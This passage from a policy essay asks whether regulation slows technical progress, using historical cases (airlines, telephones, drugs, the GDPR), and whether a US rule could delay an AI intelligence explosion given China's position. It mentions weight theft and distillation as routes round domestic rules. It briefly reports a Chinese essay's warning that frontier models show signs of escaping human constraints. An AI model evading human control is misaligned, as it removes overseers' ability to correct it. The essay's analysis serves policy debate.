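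Companies tried to influence the outcome. AT&T expected cellular service to become part of its monopoly, according to the engineers' association IEEE (2025). Motorola, which sold two-way radios for vehicles, feared for that business and lobbied the FCC. RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses* says Motorola sided with paging and radio companies that wanted several competitors, while FCC officials worried that too many would leave each with too few frequencies. In 1977 the FCC authorised one trial system for AT&T and another for Motorola and a partner.

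In 1981 the FCC compromised by allowing two licences in each market and reserving one for the incumbent local telephone company, as IEEE-USA InSight recounts. This limited newcomers to one per market. The argument over who would get the licences probably added several years to the delay. The FCC's refusal in the 1940s looks more like a bad forecast than capture, since the company it turned down was AT&T.

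AT&T couldn't launch a cellular network without permission, because the network needed radio frequencies and anyone with a receiver can detect an illegal transmitter. AI research needs computing power as much as a mobile network needs frequencies, but a developer doesn't need a licence to run experiments on chips it already has.

### The 1962 drug law

Critics of the drug industry wrote the rules for medicines. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on new drugs that were expensive and, he suspected, often useless. His proposals might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

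Before 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The 1962 amendments removed the time limit and also required proof that the drug worked. They applied to research as well as sales, since companies had to send the FDA their plans for tests on people, and the agency could change or stop the tests at any point.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced 41.5 of them a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, depending on how many prescriptions people buy and how much they spend on doctors. On data from 1948 to 1962, companies closed about two-thirds of the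 gap each year:

new drugs = 0.67 × (drugs companies want − drugs already available)

Carried forward, this predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number fell short by 25 a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He then compared what patients lost from missing drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones, and estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that he also found the law doubled the cost of developing a drug.

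The effect on entry is less clear. New combinations and copies of existing drugs fell from 298 a year to 94. Most copies came from manufacturers new to that drug, so patients had fewer sellers to choose from. Companies also focused on larger markets, where they could spread the cost of approval over more patients. The economist Marc Law notes that rules like these can raise established firms' profits by keeping out new firms and products. But drug companies had not asked for the 1962 law, so any protection it gave them was a side effect.

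### Objections to Peltzman's estimate

FDA officials and others replied that researchers had already made the easiest discoveries. The number of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which gives this explanation some support. Peltzman's equation reproduces that earlier fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data and then used it to forecast eight more.

A shortage of good ideas should have affected Britain too, though. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 it introduced only 0.52 times as many, a 54% fall in the American rate relative to Britain's. The American rate for 1966–71 was 66% below Peltzman's forecast. The British comparison is cruder, but it doesn't depend on his equation and still suggests a large effect.

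Counting drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation, so Peltzman looked at sales as well. Before the law, important new drugs made up 1.58% of prescriptions a year after their introduction. Afterwards they made up 0.57%. These figures leave out diuretics and oral contraceptives, two large groups that companies had essentially invented just before 1960. Peltzman regarded the later drugs in these groups as a by-product of research done before the law. With both groups included, the share falls from 1.77% to 1.18%, a drop of a third instead of nearly two-thirds.

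His 1973 article also does not consider safety, and a law that prevented one disaster on the scale of thalidomide would look much better than it does in his figures. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to studies like his, and concedes that there is no obvious way to tell whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or too slowly. A later paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which supports his view that waiting can do great harm.

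The law probably did slow new medicines substantially, even if Peltzman overstated the effect. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a research waiting period. Unlike the 1962 law, which had no time limit, the waiting periods proposed in 2026 would end on a known date unless an agency extended them.

### Apps and websites under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and lets people see, correct and delete what a company holds about them. Members of the European Parliament proposed thousands of amendments to the draft while technology companies lobbied hard to soften it. Its main targets included the large American companies that make money from personal data, so protecting them was not its purpose.

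*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Its model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to make them implied that the GDPR would, in the long run, reduce both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third. Much of that loss comes from apps that nobody made, because it is hard to know in advance which new app will become popular. However, NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the remaining apps became less intrusive.

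A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps the GDPR removed, because it has no control group and leaves out an important variable. The Play Store is global, so it is hard to find apps that the law could not have affected. If Google had cleared out abandoned apps in the same months, for example, the study's estimate of the GDPR's effect would have included those removals. The criticism casts more doubt on the estimate of apps removed than on the fall in new apps, though Google's policies could have affected both.

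Small vendors of advertising, visitor statistics and similar services for websites also lost market share. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, the group a privacy law should affect.

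This could happen without the large vendors winning any customers. Suppose a leading vendor has 50 of 100 contracts. If websites cancel 15 contracts and only two of them are the leader's, its share rises to 56%. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the published version, describes some of the consequences as unintended in its subtitle. This matters because Carpenter and Moss's test requires the industry to have intended the harm.

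The law's effects are also hard to measure. Goldberg points out that a website may record fewer visits because fewer people came, or because some visitors refused to let it track them. A real drop in visitors would be a harm caused by the law, while refusals would be visitors using the privacy it was meant to give them.

These studies support Erickson's fear that compliance can favour large companies. They provide much less evidence about effects on the frontier of a technology. Users lose something when fewer new apps appear, but neither study measured whether companies did less research.

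### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Who shaped the rules | Entry | Technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines, 1938–78 | Airlines and officials together | No new trunk airline in 40 years | Fast, with productivity growing 8% a year from 1948 to 1966 |
| US telephones to 1983 | The FCC, with AT&T and later Motorola lobbying it | Closed for most services, open for equipment from 1968 | Major inventions at Bell Labs, but cellular service perhaps 10 to 15 years late |
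| US medicines after 1962 | The industry's critics, after a scandal | Fewer copies and combinations | New drugs fell from 41.5 to 16.1 a year |
| EU data protection after 2018 | EU legislators, despite lobbying by large companies | New apps fell by about half, and small vendors lost most | Not measured directly |

These industries do not show the pattern that the argument about AI depends on, in which more industry influence over regulation means slower progress. Airlines had the most protective rules and fast technical progress, while the sharpest slowdown came from a drug law that the industry had not wanted. Cellular service and new medicines were slow to arrive because companies could not proceed without radio frequencies or permission to test drugs on people, which regulators controlled. No AI law in force in 2026 gives a regulator that kind of control over a developer's internal research,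 though a cap on research compute or a waiting period would.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and people remember these four because they are extreme. Economists made the Civil Aeronautics Board famous by studying its failures, and Congress then abolished it. An agency that slightly inconvenienced an industry for forty years would attract few studies, and a technology that regulation stopped at the start would leave no industry to study. So famous cases probably exaggerate what regulation usually does.

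Nobody observed any of these industries without the rules, either. California's airlines come closest, but they bought many of their aircraft second-hand from the regulated trunk airlines, so they also benefited from the regulation. Peltzman's result depends on a forecast that there would have been 41 new drugs a year without the law. If the true number were 30, the annual loss would fall from 25 drugs to 14.

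## Whether one country's rules can hold the frontier back

In the years after the 1962 US drug law, Britain introduced about twice as many new medicines as the United States. Some American patients missed out on treatments, but British research didn't harm them. An intelligence explosion in one country would affect every other country. American rules could therefore prevent one only if nobody elsewhere completed the self-improvement loop while the rules were in force.

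### Ways round a domestic rule

The most direct way round an American rule is for a foreign developer to do the research itself. China is the only other country with well-funded, highly skilled developers pursuing the frontier, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). But Chinese developers also rely on the United States. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes China's homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, researchers and data, from those it derives from American sources. These sources include smuggled chips, espionage, and the help Chinese researchers get from American models.

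Another source is distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without repeating the experiments that made the stronger model good. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

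Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a model that never leaves the company is hard to distil. But someone could steal it, because its weights (its parameters) are only a file. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) points out that in July a cybersecurity start-up broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. The start-up reached internal code, not model weights, but an intelligence agency would have far more time and money.

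Anyone can get an open-weight model without stealing it, and no government can recall downloaded copies. An American start-up too small to be covered by a cap on research compute could use a Chinese open-weight model to automate its research. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers already build products on such models.

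A frontier developer might also leave the country. The physicist Steven Koonin contrasts AI developers with banks, which can't escape their supervisors because they need a charter and access to the central bank. A developer that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source" (Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*). But it would have to move its research compute too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to all other countries combined. A developer that moved would probably have to wait a year or two for new data centres, and might need American permission to export the chips. Shifting research to a smaller American company that the law doesn't cover would be much easier, though legislators could close that gap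 themselves.

### How far behind the followers are

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. By this measure, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind (Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model was released in that time.

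The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI) finds that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Other estimates cover the average gap between open and closed models, or between the two countries' developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates the American lead.

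| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model with public closed models, on general ability | 3 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight with closed models, on length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model with closed models, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AI Futures Project | American with Chinese developers | 4–8 months |
| Wang | American with Chinese developers | 6–9 months |

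How far Kimi trails the best American models depends heavily on the test. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The firm then added real software engineering, scientific tasks and more unpublished questions. On the new version Kimi scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and ranked twelfth. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after Kimi came out, which explains part of the change. But the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng thinks the new tests may also have exposed a gap that the old ones missed (Qi (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？* [Why are American large models ahead again?]). The added tasks are closer to AI research than the old ones, so three months may understate the lead that matters here.

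The measurements also cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. An intelligence explosion would start with private models, and outsiders know little about those in either country. Anthropic's paper reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves, so even the gap between the two countries' public models may become harder to measure.

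### The case that the United States can afford to slow down

These figures don't show what would happen if American developers slowed down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the country has room to do so because its main advantage is a lead of several years in computing power, rather than a few months in research. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute at about nine to one. Wang estimates roughly seven to one, which Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% also imply.

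That ratio compares whole countries. A leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models. The growth law described earlier gives the same figure when λ is 0.5, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. An American developer could therefore slow down a good deal and still keep pace.

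The rest of the compute could serve customers and the armed forces. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and devotes half of it to research. If the United States matched that half, it would have 8.5 of its 9 units left, 17 times what China would have left. If four American developers each matched China's half unit, the United States would still have 14 times as much left as China.

Parrack also thinks that pacing might not slow developers much, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Avoiding such setbacks would offset some of the delay from pacing, but probably not the whole year that Larsen and Dean expect from a 15% research cap. Parrack's stronger argument is that a slower pace would give frontier developers time to improve their security. They are not on course to protect themselves against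 a state, and if China can steal a model's weights, the lead could disappear overnight.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies keep competing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated computing power matters more than national totals, and that China has enough chips to match the leading American training runs. On Parrack's figures, an American developer with a quarter of the country's compute would have 2.25 units, more than China's entire stock. But a 15% cap would leave it only 0.34 units for research, while a pooled Chinese project could use 0.5. The cap would have to be at least 22% for the American company to keep up, so Congress might need to loosen it if China pooled its chips.

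The next danger is that the United States slows down and its export controls on chips fail. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and cites an analysis that put the Chinese company Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, but the gap is large even without its evidence. China would have to add eight times its current stock of computing power to match what America has now, and American companies would keep buying in the meantime. If the controls failed, America's advantage would therefore take years rather than weeks to erode.

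The United States might also lose its lead by accident. If it did, it could speed up again, because developers under a cap keep their chips. Suppose China got ahead by three months of progress at an American developer's full speed. If that developer worked 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival, it would catch up in a little over six months. This works only if American officials notice in time, and they might not know about China's best internal models. It also fails if self-improvement has gone so far that having the better model matters more than having more chips.

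### Whether the followers would slow down too

The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal or copy. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American research stopped completely, although the current lead is only four to eight months.

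A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose China is six months behind. If Chinese developers could no longer copy new American work, and having fewer chips made their research take 1.9 times as long, they would need 6 × 1.9 = 11.4 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, instead of the six months they would need at the Americans' pace.

Nobody knows how much of China's AI progress is homegrown. Moonshot and DeepSeek have made real advances in efficiency, partly because they had fewer chips, and such advances would continue without any American model to copy. A steady gap of a few months doesn't settle the question, because a developer that copies everything and one that does its own research at the same speed as American companies would both stay a constant distance behind. The best test would be whether Chinese progress slows when American companies block distillation.

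Some writers go further than Parrack. The essay *America First* claims that no other country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow AI progress alone. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy to say that Americans cannot regulate AI because China will not. Even if both points are correct, other countries might catch up during a long American pause.

### Koonin's case against relying on restraint

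Koonin, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, makes the fullest case on the other side. He thinks no country can control the development of more capable models worldwide, though he supports regulating how people use AI and would make American developers keep detailed safety records for the government.

Koonin begins with verification. Inspectors can look for the large plants and rare materials that nuclear weapons require, but AI uses ordinary commercial chips and published methods. He argues that outsiders couldn't distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster from running a weather forecast.

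That example is well short of the frontier. Developers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. With 15 trillion tokens, Koonin's model would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. A developer trying to automate AI research would also need chips to run experiments and thousands of AI researchers, and a building that holds 100,000 chips is hard to hide. Koonin is more convincing about what those chips are doing, which outsiders can't see.

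Koonin's argument from self-interest doesn't depend on technology. States keep agreements only when complying does little harm to their interests. He points to climate agreements whose results have fallen far short of their targets, and to signatories that violated the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. A country that gave up AI progress would lose military power as well as money, and its temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive. Open societies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also argues from game theory that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work.

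Koonin adds that restraint would be unpopular at home because it would delay better medicine, weather forecasts and crops. He calls rules that slow Western developers without slowing others equally "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

This conclusion is too strong if much of China's progress comes from American progress. A slowdown would then leave Chinese developers less to copy, and could preserve more of the American lead than racing ahead and having the weights stolen. Koonin wants developers to secure their weights, but he doesn't consider whether slowing down would help. His objection is much stronger against a long slowdown, because the longer American developers wait, the less a follower's progress depends on what it copied from them.

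Koonin would limit international agreements to narrow subjects, such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks the systems that control nuclear weapons. Such agreements could prevent terrible harm, but a developer could obey all of them and still automate its research. In a separate piece for the Hoover Institution, Koonin's colleague Niall Ferguson calls for the United States and China to agree on AI arms control. Even people who share Koonin's worries about the rivalry therefore disagree about whether a broader agreement is possible.

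### What an agreement would have to verify

The most detailed public draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Today's frontier models use more than a hundred times as much compute as the draft would allow, so the agreement would halt frontier training, not just slow it.

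Inspectors would first have to find the chips. The draft requires members to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared and monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 6 × 10^15 operations a second. They could reach the lower threshold in 18 days but would need five years to reach the upper one, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring couldn't easily break the ban.

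Inspectors would also have to check how the declared chips are used, since members could go on using existing models. They would have to monitor research too, because if software efficiency kept rising 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, a 10^24 FLOP run would match today's 10^26 FLOP models in less than four years. The draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because ideas are easy to hide. The draft relies on several kinds of monitoring, including interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

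An agreement that only slowed research would need different evidence. If it capped each country's research compute, inspectors would need to know how much of the other side's computing power went to research. Embedded auditors might be enough for an American company, but a government can tamper with equipment in its own data centres. The AI Futures Project therefore wants engineers to develop hardware to verify compute use, such as taps that record traffic between chips.

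With λ at 0.5, a country that hid 4% of its research chips and stopped using the rest for research could still make progress at 20% of full speed. If the agreement collapsed, both sides could also move large numbers of chips back into research at once. To stop either side from exploiting a collapse, the AI Futures Project proposes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

Governments have not built such a system, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States start smaller, by using its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid progress.

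### China's position in late 2026

Chinese officials have begun to describe the danger in similar terms. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

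The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Standards that apply during development could cover research inside companies, which most American rules do not restrict. But the announcement included no cap on research compute and no waiting period.

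China has also proposed export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a draft of October 16 covers 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use it through a website or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so existing open-weight models would stay available. The controls would keep some Chinese technology in China without slowing Chinese research.

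It is hard to tell how far Beijing would go in a negotiation. A country that is behind has reason to encourage the leader to slow down, and it can issue warnings without committing to anything. But an AI that nobody could control would endanger Chinese leaders as much as anyone else. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Threats might help, but they could also convince Beijing that the slowdown is meant to hold China back.

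### How long an American rule could last

Without an agreement, an American rule can delay the world's first intelligence explosion only until a developer elsewhere starts one. Suppose American developers at full speed would need *M* more months to reach an explosion, China is *L* months behind, and Chinese developers take *r* times as long to make the same progress. Then:

longest delay = *r* · (*M* + *L*) − *M*

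If *M* is 12 months, the longest delays are:

| American lead when the rule begins | Chinese research equally fast (*r* = 1) | American research 1.9 times as fast (*r* = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None, because China has stolen the best weights | None | 11 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 18 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 26 months |

These are upper limits for any American rule, even a complete halt. They assume that China neither slows down by choice nor gains many more chips. The right-hand column is probably more accurate while the gap in computing power lasts. But it also assumes that copying adds nothing further to China's progress, which would require American developers to stop most distillation and theft.

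A one-year slowdown would fit within most of the figures in the right-hand column, so competition from China isn't a good reason to reject a 15% research cap, provided that American developers protect their weights. A five-year slowdown would need China's cooperation or a much larger American advantage. On these figures, an American rule could hold the frontier back for roughly one to two years before a Chinese developer made it irrelevant, or for only a few months if Chinese research proved as fast as American research.

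The nuclear precedent suggests that captured regulation might hold back American AI for decades, but China would not have to wait for American regulators. Unless other countries restrained their own developers, even the most obstructive American agency could only postpone an intelligence explosion and change where it began. The same limit applies to rules that are sound policy rather than the result of capture.
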